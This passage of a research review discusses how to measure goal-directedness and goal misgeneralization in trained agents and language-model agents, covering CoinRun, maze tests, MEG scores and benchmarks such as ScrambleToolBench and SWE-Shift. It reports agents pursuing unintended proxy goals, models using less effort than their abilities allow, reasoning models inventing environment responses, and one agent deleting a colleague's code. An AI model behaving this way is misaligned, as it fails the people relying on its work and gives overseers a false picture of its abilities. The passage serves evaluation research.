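| CoinRun | Touching a coin, always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Went to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching cheese, always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
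| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89 percent of the time (102 runs) |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Keys in the last task are useful only for opening chests, and half of the keys in the test were not needed. The network collected them anyway, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many it had. Like the mouse that likes levers, it kept pursuing a means that was no longer useful. This habit did little harm in training, where keys were scarce.

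### Scores before and after the coin moves

In the training levels, a policy reaches the coin if and only if it reaches the end. So, as with the mice whose cheese was always on the right, any network gets the same MEG for both goals, no matter how many training levels the tester records.

Moving the coin in some levels makes it possible to tell whether a network's goal is to reach the end or to get the coin. Suppose each level is a choice between two routes, one of which always leads to the end and leads to the coin in 98 percent of levels. A network that always heads for the end has a MEG of 0.69 toward the end and 0.60 toward the coin. A hundred typical runs, two of them with a moved coin, favor "reach the end" over "get the coin" by odds of about 18,000 to 1. If the coin never moves, the odds are still 1 to 1 after a million runs.

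Langosco and colleagues built an optimality measure into their formal definition of misgeneralization. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment while Orseau's method still favors the agent description over the device description. Orseau ran their test of this definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld, where lower numbers mean a description fits better.

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
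|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal, which has not moved | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the goal's old place after it has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, except along one memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method identifies the incompetent policy but gives the misgeneralizing and robust policies the same probability of being an agent, which is reasonable because both head efficiently toward some location. To tell them apart, the tester has to find which goal best fits each policy's behavior, and can do so with the same formulas once the goal has moved. However, a script generated these paths, not a trained network. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible prior weights for the possible goals are hard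 to choose.

### What the CoinRun network was heading for

In the CoinRun tests, the network might have been heading for the end of the level or for the tall wall beside which the coin used to lie. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable after training, so that pushing right at the wall carried the player through instead of leaving it where it was. The network reached the wall in 114 runs, and in all of them it went through and kept moving right.

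The network also had a critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the player reached the wall, but the actor carried on past it. In Kenton and colleagues' analysis, the actor adapts to the critic's estimates, but that applies only during training. A frozen actor no longer adapts, so it can act against the critic's estimates in every run.

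The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralization, and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. That description doesn't seem quite right, because the network went straight past that location when the wall was permeable.

Even "it wants to go right" may attribute too much to the network. A network that only had a habit of pressing the right-hand button and jumping at obstacles would have behaved the same way. Swapping the buttons is the obvious test for a habit, but it can't reveal the goal of a frozen network with no memory. A network that seeks coins and one that seeks the end of the level would both keep pressing the buttons they learned and go the wrong way. Moving the coin separates these two networks by changing their circumstances without changing the effects of their actions.

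This complicates MacDermott and colleagues' suggestion that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might distinguish true goals from spurious ones. Kenton and colleagues let the system settle on a new policy after each change, which a frozen network can't do. The informative interventions in CoinRun gave the network no chance to learn. The suggestion seems right if it means predicting what a fixed policy does in altered conditions, but that is a different test from checking whether the policy adapts.

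The problem of the two robots that differ only in which way they turn at the front door is also especially likely to arise with trained networks, because a network may be competent only where it trained. Suppose each wing of the building has ten forks, each with food down one branch, and the utility is the amount of food collected. Both robots trained only in the left wing, so they always choose correctly there and choose at random in the right wing. The robot that turns left has a MEG of 6.9 nats, and the one that turns right has a MEG of zero.

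If a tester carried each robot into each wing, both robots would score 6.9 in the left wing and zero in the right. Their original scores differed because of a single choice at the door. An intervention is useful here too, even though neither robot adapts to anything.

### How training settles on the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues also varied the training. When they put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the network became much better at going to the coin. This comes close to the experiment that Kenton and colleagues' definition calls for, because the researchers changed how the world worked and the training process responded by settling on a different policy, as an agent should. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each training level was enough for the network to find coins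 anywhere.

Training changed the network's behavior more slowly in the maze with cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The network kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though this sometimes took it to the wrong place. Kenton and colleagues' theorem assumes that an agent adopts the best policy after every change, but training did not always give this network the best policy.

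Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why that can happen. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the unintended goal is also best for the intended one. Suppose a policy can earn between 0 and 1 in any level, and a share α of the training levels distinguish the two goals. A policy that is best for the unintended goal in every level then falls short of the best possible average by at most α. If training stops within ε of that best average, and α is no greater than ε, it may stop at this policy.

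With 2 percent of the coins moved, a training run that came within 0.02 of the best average could still produce a network that ignores coins. Langosco and colleagues mostly got better results, so the theorem describes a possible outcome but doesn't predict the usual one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy based on *regret*, the difference between what a policy earns in a level and what the best policy would earn there. A second program searches for levels where the network's regret is highest, and the network trains on those. If the network ignores the cheese, these will be levels where the cheese is away from the corner. Because a policy can see the level, a single policy can be the best in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε therefore earns within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels.

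In the gridworld experiments, policies trained with methods of this kind misgeneralized less than policies trained on randomly drawn levels, but they still sometimes misgeneralized. These methods also require that the trainers can produce the distinguishing levels and reward the right behavior in them.

Training longer does not help if no training situation distinguishes the goals. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers this case. Suppose an intended and an unintended utility function have the same best policies under every intervention that occurs in training, but under some other intervention the best policies for the unintended function score very badly on the intended one. A system that skillfully pursues the unintended function under every intervention will then pass training perfectly and fail under the new one. The lemma assumes that training may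 return any capable system that passes, so it doesn't show how likely training is to return this one.

A policy can fail after a change without pursuing the wrong goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision tree policy, whose rules a person can read, trained in a gridworld where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The policy got stuck when either was somewhere else. The paper's case study argues that readable rules expose goal misgeneralization, and the problem was indeed visible in the rules before the test. But under the definitions of Langosco and colleagues, getting stuck is a failure of capability, and the policy may not have been pursuing any other goal.

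### Changing the reward after training

The largest recent experiment changed the reward partway through training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12 networks to find an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes. The networks received 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 on every other step. After 3 million steps, Brown and Young trained copies of each network for another 3 million steps with a new target object. This gave them 108 networks, 96 of them trained in two stages.

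They then froze the networks and put them in mazes with two objects. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a color or shape that no network had met in training, and ran each network 100 times on each pair. To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score such that

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

MEG makes predictions of the same form for a choice between two options. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object a network would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Training had rewarded the networks for only one or two objects, so it did not directly make their other choices consistent. A utility function over objects thus describes these frozen policies well in conditions they never trained in, although none of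 them is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

A network that had first learned to find one object also tended to keep favoring that object's features after the second stage, even when they played no part in the new reward. Where the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly. The old preferences could persist because the old target never appeared during the second stage of these runs, so favoring it did not reduce the reward. But this is a problem for the theorem of Kenton and colleagues, which assumes that an agent always chooses among equally good policies in the same order, because here that order depended on the network's training history.

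It is also hard to predict which feature a network will follow. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's networks more than color did, but Langosco and colleagues' network followed color over shape, preferring the yellow gem to the red line.

### Policies that learn with frozen parameters

The CoinRun network had no memory and saw only the current image, so it could not detect during a run that something had changed. Other networks carry information from one step to the next. In meta-reinforcement learning, trainers vary the task between episodes, so the network must infer during each episode which version it faces. After training, its parameters are also frozen, but its memory keeps changing.

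Suppose such a network controls the mouse in the row of three squares. Each episode has 20 runs, the mouse can see the cheese, and in half of the episodes its controls are swapped throughout. The network learns to press toward the cheese in the first run and, if the mouse misses, to reverse its presses for the rest of the episode. It gets the cheese 20 times in a normal episode and 19 times in a swapped one. The follower, which has no memory, gets it 20 times in a normal episode and never in a swapped one.

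If the utility is the number of pieces of cheese, the follower's MEG over these episodes is zero, because it is right half the time. The network with memory scores 13.2 nats out of a possible 13.9, falling short only because its first press is unpredictable.

Whether the frozen network passes the intervention test depends on what counts as a run. If the tester treats the whole episode as one run and swaps the controls in every episode from then on, a system that could settle on a new policy would learn to reverse its first press and get all 20 pieces of cheese. The frozen network still misses the first piece every time, because its rule for turning what it has seen into a press hasn't changed, so on this reading it is not an agent. If the tester instead treats each attempt at a piece as a run, the network does adapt, because it presses differently once the controls have been swapped.

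The shorter unit seems the better choice. The network adapts on the basis of earlier runs, as the mouse in Kenton and colleagues' example does. An animal may also learn by rules that stay much the same throughout its life. A tester who treated a rat's whole life as one run would conclude that the rat never adapts either, which hardly anyone would accept.

Even with the shorter unit, the network might fail the full procedure. Suppose the tester moves the mouse to a random square regardless of what it presses, and compares feeding it every time with never feeding it. The mouse reverses its presses after the first run if it is never fed, but not if it is always fed. So the network responds to the feeding rule even when its presses make no difference. This means the arrow is not terminal, and the procedure doesn't label the presses as a decision. To pass, the network would have to compare what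 happens after each kind of press, find no difference and stop responding. Rats come closer to this, because they press less when free water makes pressing pointless. A network might also learn to do this if its training included episodes in which nothing it did mattered.

Memory doesn't protect a network against goal misgeneralization. Suppose trainers changed what the buttons do from one CoinRun level to the next but always left the coin at the end. A network with memory could learn to work out the buttons in each new level, and so adapt to changes that no network without memory could handle. It might still run past a coin in the middle of a level.

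## Testing language-model agents by interventions and by optimality

A language model has frozen parameters and a memory, like the network that worked out its controls again in each episode. Its memory is its *context*, the text it has read and written so far. A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next command. If a command's effect changes, the model can read the unexpected result and choose differently. A new conversation starts without that experience, so a tester who wants to see adaptation has to treat each command or task, rather than the whole conversation, as one run.

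Language-model agents are also unusual in that they usually get their goal from the prompt. An experimenter may need only one sentence to change that goal, whereas changing how much a rat values a food requires feeding the rat or making it ill.

### Goals that arrive in the prompt

An agent that goes to whichever dock its prompt names is like the robot that fetched whichever balloon its instructions named. For such agents, MacDermott and colleagues advise including the instruction among the target variables, since otherwise the agent seems to have no preference. With the instruction included, the best-fitting utility function assigns higher utility when the agent goes to the dock named in the instruction.

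That function describes a goal of following instructions, which affects how to interpret the experiment. If the agent's goal is to reach a particular dock, naming another one changes the value of reaching that dock. If its goal is to do what the prompt says, the new name is just a change in circumstances, like moving the cheese to the other side while the mouse can see it. A lookup table that stores one route for each name would respond to the new name in the same way.

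Scoring an agent on its own text is a poor test of whether it has a goal, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when utility is defined over its own actions. A model that always gives the same 100-token reply, choosing each token from 50,000, scores about 1,082 nats even if the reply is gibberish. If the model varies its replies, the tester can set the utility of each reply to the logarithm of its probability, which predicts the model perfectly at β = 1. The score is then the maximum minus the entropy of the replies, so it measures the text's predictability, not its purpose. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider such a score uninformative, and testers look at effects outside the text, such as the square an agent reaches or the tower it builds.

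### How much of its ability a model uses

Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues chose towers for *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If R is the result that the agent gets on average, R₀ the average result of random actions, and R* the best average that the agent's abilities allow, then

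GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

For example, suppose an agent has three blocks with random heights between 5 and 10 centimeters and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimeters. If the agent measures the blocks well enough to average 16 centimeters but its towers average 15.75, it scores 0.75.

R* is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what a model would do if it made full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and test the model on each one separately. In the tower task, each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height, and the prompt says that repeated measurements help. For a block of 7.5 centimeters, one measurement is typically off by about 0.75 centimeters, and the average of nine by about 0.25. The researchers first ask the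 model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers that an agent with those errors would build if it always picked the blocks it believed to be tallest. R* is the average height of these towers.

A second task gives the model the blocks' heights and asks it to plan two towers that are as nearly equal in height as possible. A third also asks it to build those towers, while the program replaces 20 percent of its commands with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant Wikipedia passages. The fourth combines the other three, so the model has to measure, plan and build. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks, in March and April 2025. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's responses.

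No model was clearly fully goal-directed on the first and last tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with too much uncertainty to rule out a perfect score. All the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. The models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model.

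The researchers also added encouragement or discouragement to the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still far below what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse, especially with five blocks. The discouraging prompt resembles devaluing a rat's food, since it makes the outcome worthless without changing the actions. But Adams and Dickinson's rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, whereas the model read the discouragement next to the task. The model may have worked less because the outcome was worthless, or it may write sloppier answers after a dismissive sentence.

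GD belongs to neither family, though it is closer to the optimality measures. MEG compares the agent's choices with those expected of an agent pursuing a given goal, while GD compares the agent's average result with the best it could have got. Both need a utility function, or a return that plays the same role, and both describe behavior under the conditions the tester chooses. Dividing by ability also gives a strange result for systems with no alternatives. If a tester counts turning left as an ability the reflex mouse lacks, always going right is the best policy available to it, so its GD toward the cheese is 1 even when nine out of ten pieces lie on the left. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem because their models demonstrably could take more measurements.

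Their method depends on models making a full effort on the subtasks. A model that also holds back on these will appear less able than it is, and its score will be too high. The researchers excluded runs that a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, which happened occasionally with the smaller models. A low score also doesn't show whether a model has other goals. For example, training may have taught it to keep its answers short, and measuring each block only once could be a compromise between that and building the tower.

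None of the four tasks is an intervention test, because none gives a command a lasting new effect. The random replacement of commands is more like ice on the mouse's floor, and it stays the same throughout. A separate task is a good test of persistence in Nagel's sense. The model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a certain height, and the model can rebuild it or give up. Models with higher GD scores generally rebuilt more, except for the Gemini models. The blocks behave the same way after the collapse, so this is a test of changed circumstances.

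### GPT-OSS-20B on a board

Arghal and colleagues compared an agent's moves directly with the best ones. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a board with walls and a goal, and asked for one move at a time. The 300 boards ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes, and the model made ten attempts at each. Only some parts of the study are optimality tests.

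| What the researchers did | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compared each move with the best moves | Optimality | 97.3 percent of moves optimal on the smallest boards, 78.7 percent on the largest |
| Reflected, rotated or transposed the board, or swapped start and goal | Changed circumstances | No significant difference |
| Blocked the way with a door that needs a key | Optimality, with an intermediate goal | Reached the goal in every run, with 98.7 percent of moves optimal |
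| Removed the door but left the key | A means cut off from its end | Picked up the key in 17 percent of runs |
| Put a useless key on one of two equally short routes | Changed circumstances | Picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs |
| Trained probes to read the board from the model's internal activity | Neither | Identified about 70 percent of squares |
| Copied internal activity from one run into another | Intervention inside the model | No effect in one layer at a time; changed the move when done in all layers |

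The share of optimal moves fell from 100 percent in open rooms to 66.6 percent in mazes. These figures are not directly comparable, because a maze has only one optimal move at each step, while an open room has two whenever the goal lies diagonally. Random moves would therefore be optimal 25 percent of the time in the maze and 50 percent of the time in such a room. MEG corrects for this difference. If the agent's mistakes in the maze are spread evenly over the three wrong moves, a prediction that matches this pattern scores about 0.38 nats per move out of a possible 1.39. When two moves are optimal, as in the open room, even a perfect agent scores only 0.69.

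The rotations show that the model was not just exploiting a preferred direction. For success and for the share of optimal moves, the p-values ranged from 0.18 to 0.95 over 300 pairs of boards, and the effects were small. But on a rotated board the agent only has to send different commands, and each command still has its usual effect. To test whether the agent adapts to changed consequences, the researchers would have had to change what the commands do and leave the board in place. Even then, the agent could not have adapted, because the prompt contains the current board and no record of earlier moves. In this set-up, GPT-OSS-20B is in the same position as the CoinRun network, though it might be able to adapt with a longer context.

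The useless key comes closest to the intervention test. The researchers removed the door that made the key worth having, much as an experimenter disconnects a lever from the cheese, and the model dropped the key in most runs. But when it made a wrong move, that move led toward the key 75 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. This tendency could be a weak goal of collecting keys or only a habit. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to change how the agent picks up a key, as with the lever. The 67.3 percent in the layout with two routes is harder to interpret, because it shows a bias only if the model would otherwise split evenly between the routes.

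A move that is wrong on the actual board may be right on the board as the model represents it, so the researchers examined the model's internal activity. They trained a small neural network to predict from this activity whether a given square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even on the largest boards. A linear probe was much less accurate, at 39.1 percent on 11-by-11 boards against the network's 75.7 percent. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probes recovered less of the board, but another probe predicted the next move with 66 percent accuracy, up from 42 percent (random guessing would give 25 percent).

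Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the board the probe had decoded. Of the moves that were wrong on the real board, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded one. They infer that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the board rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This answers the objection to MEG about false beliefs, but the evidence is mixed. Overall, the decoded board explained the model's moves less well than the real one did. A board with the goal in a random place would also make many wrong moves look right, since in an open room up to half of all moves bring the agent closer to any given square. The share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded board was 88.4 percent on fairly open boards, well above half, but only 37.4 percent in mazes.

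It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. The researchers copied activity into a single layer from a run in which the agent or goal was in a different position, and the chosen move never changed in 456 attempts. It changed only when they copied all the layers at once, which is much like showing the model a different board.

### Commands that change their meaning

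The closest match to the crossed-wires test is *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, August 2026), which gave agents a simulated computer with 28 commands under meaningless names such as fn_d588. An agent has to discover by trial and error which name lists files and which one tests a network connection, and use them to solve five tasks in a row. In the drift condition, seven of the names change functions between tasks. Suppose name 1 read files, name 2 listed users and name 3 tested connections. After the drift, name 1 tests connections, name 2 reads files and name 3 lists users.

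Each model had 20 attempts at the five tasks, with up to 100 actions per task. The table shows in how many attempts each model solved all five tasks, its average number of actions in those attempts, and how often per task it called a name whose function had changed.

| Model | Completed, fixed names | Completed, drift | Actions, fixed names | Actions, drift | Outdated calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
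| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 20 | 115.8 | 193.6 | 2.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 18 | 80.8 | 152.4 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20 | 18 | 94.5 | 162.7 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 7 | 106.6 | 158.9 | 2.38 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 11 | 5 | 129.7 | 203.0 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 86.0 | – | 0.83 |

Unlike the follower mouse, the best models thus find another command that brings about the same result when one stops working, and they do this with frozen weights. The weaker models often keep using the old means, much as the headless frog waved its stump. In one attempt, Qwen had been searching for files with a command that returned nothing after drift changed it, and the model kept calling it with slightly different search terms.

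Toh and colleagues are more critical of the successful models, because there is a much quicker way to recover. In the example with three names, an agent that needs to read a file calls name 1 and finds that it now tests connections. Name 3 used to do that, so the agent tries name 3, which now lists users. Name 2 used to do that, so the agent tries name 2, which now reads files. With seven names in the cycle, following this chain takes at most six extra calls per task. The average is 4.25, since sometimes none of the four commands a task needs has moved. At their highest reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 5.6 times as many extra actions as this method and Claude Sonnet 5 used 7.5 times as many. Gemini tried the next name in the chain within three actions 11.0 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent expected from choosing at random among the known names.

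This finding is about skill. A mouse that tries every movement until one brings cheese is adapting to the swap, even if a cleverer mouse would work out the right movement. Claude Sonnet 5 adapted in all 20 attempts, so it fits Kenton and colleagues' short definition of an agent. Their full procedure also requires breaking the link between the commands and success, for instance by accepting every answer, to see whether the agent stops caring which command does what. Nobody did this, so the experiment does not identify an agent's final goal, although the instructions make one explanation much more likely than the others.

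The verdict also applies to the model in a particular set-up, not to its weights alone. With low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 2 of 20 attempts under drift instead of 18. When Toh and colleagues let models keep notes that stayed in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 12 attempts instead of 7, though it called outdated names slightly more often.

### A workspace that changes halfway through

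In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent models on real programming tasks. They let an agent work for a while, saved everything, and continued from that point twice, once as before and once with a relevant change that left the task solvable. This is a cleaner comparison than adding a sentence to a conversation, as Ward and colleagues did with GPT-4, because both continuations share the same history up to the change.

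The 120 scenarios cover all three readings of the varied-means condition. A colleague may edit the code that the agent is working on (changed circumstances), a tool may start requiring a different form of call (changed consequences), or the user may revise the goal (changed value). The researchers made each change at nine points and ran 17 systems, all of which did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35 percent of the unchanged continuations and 24.79 percent of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.01 to 18.33 percent.

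Huang and colleagues note that they could not control the models' randomness, but chance does not explain the drop. Suppose an agent succeeds from a given saved point with probability p, which varies from point to point. Among the points where it succeeded once, a second attempt with nothing changed would succeed at a rate of E[p²] / E[p], which is never lower than E[p]. For GPT-6 Astra, that rate is at least 67 percent, but it kept only 30.2 percent of its successes after a change.

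It is less clear how many of these failures are failures to adapt. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every applicable check, including checks that the agent preserved other people's work and looked at up-to-date evidence. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed the original problem and passed all 39 tests, but removed a function that a colleague had added in the meantime. It achieved the original goal but missed a requirement that the change had introduced. All 17 systems scored zero when a tool or session changed, on a measure that usually requires success in both continuations. Since several of Toh and colleagues' models coped with commands that changed outright, these zeros may reflect the strict scoring as much as an inability to find new means.

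In five of the systems, the researchers also tested what would help the agent adapt. They told it that something had changed, then let it look up the current state, and finally deleted the dialogue from before the change. Together, these steps raised the success rate on both continuations by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11 and 18 percent. Deleting the old dialogue helped most in four of the five systems. A frozen model learns about a change through its context, but the context also preserves the information the model relied on before the change.

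### One agent, both tests

None of these four studies applies both kinds of measure to the same agent. Everitt et al. and Arghal et al. score performance while commands keep their usual effects. Toh et al. and Huang et al. intervene to change what happens and count successes, but they don't measure how well a utility function predicts the agent's choices.

GPT-OSS-20B comes closest to being an exception, because it was given both Arghal and colleagues' test and Toh and colleagues'. It completed 12 of 20 attempts in ScrambleToolBench with ordinary command names, but solved no tasks with meaningless names, even before any names had changed. Its score of zero under drift therefore doesn't show whether it would adapt, and neither does its score on the boards.

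## Scoring optimality across interventions

A MEG score describes a system in the environment where it ran, while the intervention test compares the system's policies across environments. A tester could combine the two by altering the environment, scoring the system again for the same utility function, and repeating this for many alterations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that running MEG in altered environments may fix its failure to generalize, but they leave the method to future work. A simple version would have three steps:

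1. Choose a utility function U and a list of altered environments.
2. Let the system run in each one, with whatever chance to learn the test allows, and record the policy it ends up with.
3. Compute the signed variant of MEG toward U in each environment, without changing U.

The result is a list of scores, which we can call the system's profile for U.

### What a profile can show

If a system follows a best policy for U in every environment on the list, and no single policy is best in all of them, the system must have changed its policy somewhere. It therefore passes both the optimality test and the short form of the intervention test. But "go to the cheese" is the best policy for a mouse wherever the cheese lies, so a mouse that always follows it can have a perfect profile on a list that only moves the cheese. To require a change of policy, the list must also change what the mouse's movements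 do.

Neither test result implies a perfect profile. The follower's perfect score in one environment gives no information about its score after somebody swaps its controls. A system can also adapt once without having a constant goal. For example, a fickle mouse might go to the cheese until somebody swaps its controls, and then always make the movement that now takes it right. Its policy has changed, but no single goal over squares and cheese explains both policies. If the cheese is equally often on each side, the mouse's score toward the cheese falls from 0.69 to 0, and its score toward being on the right rises from 0 to 0.69.

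Holding the utility function fixed is not enough if the function can depend on any variable. The fickle mouse scores 0.69 in both environments under a utility function that rewards reaching the cheese while the controls are normal and the right-hand square after they are altered. The tester therefore has to exclude the alteration, as well as the system's own actions, from the target variables.

For the three mice of the earlier comparison, with the cheese equally often on each side, the signed scores toward the cheese are:

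| | Normal controls | Swapped controls | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex mouse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Learner | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average is the same for the follower, which always gets the cheese in the normal environment, and a mouse that ignores cheese. Ranking by the lowest score puts the follower below the reflex mouse, which seems worse. Reporting each score separately avoids both problems.

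Fitting one rationality parameter β to both environments doesn't help either. If we predict that the follower gets the cheese with probability p, whatever its controls do, the average log-probability is ½ log p + ½ log(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, so the follower scores zero, like the reflex mouse.

The profile settles much of the dispute about the follower. MEG and the intervention test gave different results because they use different columns of the table. People can agree on what the columns contain and still disagree about whether the second column matters for having a goal.

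### What robust success requires

High scores across many environments are strong evidence, because a system can't get them without a lot of information about how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a version of this information requirement. They measure performance by *regret*, the gap between the expected utility of the agent's policy and that of the best policy. The agent faces a large set of local interventions, each of which fixes, shifts or otherwise remaps a variable's values without regard to the other variables. The set includes mixtures, in which one of several interventions happens with known probabilities. The proof assumes that the agent knows which intervention has occurred and that at least one intervention changes the best policy.

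Their theorem states that anyone who knows the agent's best policy under every such change, along with its utility function and the list of variables, can reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of everything that influences the utility. It holds for almost all environments, except a few finely balanced ones that hide a variable's influence. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these changes.

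The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a mouse chooses between two cups, one of which hides a piece of cheese. When a lamp is on, the cheese is under the left cup with probability 0.7. The mouse knows this, but the researcher doesn't. The researcher turns the lamp on with probability q and otherwise puts the cheese under the right cup, and the mouse knows q but can't see which has happened. Its chances of getting the cheese are

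left: 0.7q

right: 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q.

The two are equal at q = 5/7, or about 0.71. If the researcher sees the mouse switch cups at that value, she can calculate that the hidden probability is 1/(2q) = 0.7. She then repeats the procedure with the lamp off, and if she gets a different number, the lamp affects where the cheese is. A researcher can recover the whole model by applying this method to one variable after another.

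A less careful mouse makes the researcher's estimate less accurate. If the mouse tolerates a regret of 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the estimate can fall anywhere between 0.67 and 0.74.

The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the utility through the environment, such as the mouse's choice of cup, which doesn't move the cheese. It therefore doesn't cover a mouse that walks to its cheese, or the test with swapped controls. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* gives a method for them, but it assumes that the researcher already knows how the decision affects the variables directly downstream of it. For the mouse, this means knowing how its movement determines its position, which is what swapping the controls changes.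 Their later conference paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), proves that agents which adapt to such changes must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the environment.

Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's policies contain the same information as the model. A lookup table listing the best policy for every change would also qualify. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes the same limit of a related theorem, which shows that a policy encodes a model but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and Everitt's theorem thus supports part of what Heyes and Dickinson asked for. An animal that succeeds under enough changes must carry information about what leads to what, but its success doesn't show that this information takes the form of a belief.

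### Narrowing down the goal

Richens and Everitt's researcher knows the utility function and works out the probabilities, but a tester who knows the probabilities can use the same kind of switch in the agent's choice to work out a utility function. Suppose a mouse values cheese at 1, nothing at 0, and seeds at some unknown number u between them. If going left always brings cheese and going right always brings seeds, the mouse goes left whatever u is. Behavior in one environment can therefore be consistent with many utility functions, which is the usual difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning.

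Suppose going left now brings cheese with probability r and nothing otherwise, while going right still brings seeds. The best choice is left if r is greater than u and right if it is smaller. A mouse that goes right at r = 0.5 and left at r = 0.7 must value seeds at between 0.5 and 0.7, and testing more values of r narrows the range. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's result, which Arghal and colleagues cite, generalizes this idea and has the same weakness, because it assumes an agent that always chooses perfectly.

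The method also assumes that the mouse knows the probabilities. A mouse that switches at r = 0.6 may value seeds at 0.6, or it may value them at 0.3 and believe that the cheese comes half as often as it really does. Testing more values of r doesn't help, because both mice make the same choice at every one. The drowning wasp raised the same problem. To separate the two explanations, the tester has to test the mouse's beliefs separately, for example by offering it two cups that both hide seeds with known probabilities.

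### How far one environment predicts others

If testing many environments is impractical, a tester might try to predict most of the profile from a few of them. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far this is possible. They assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it maximizes a known utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

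Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's blood pressure influences the outcome, and the AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient:

| | Types of patient | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Poor blood pressure | 3 | 1 | 1 |

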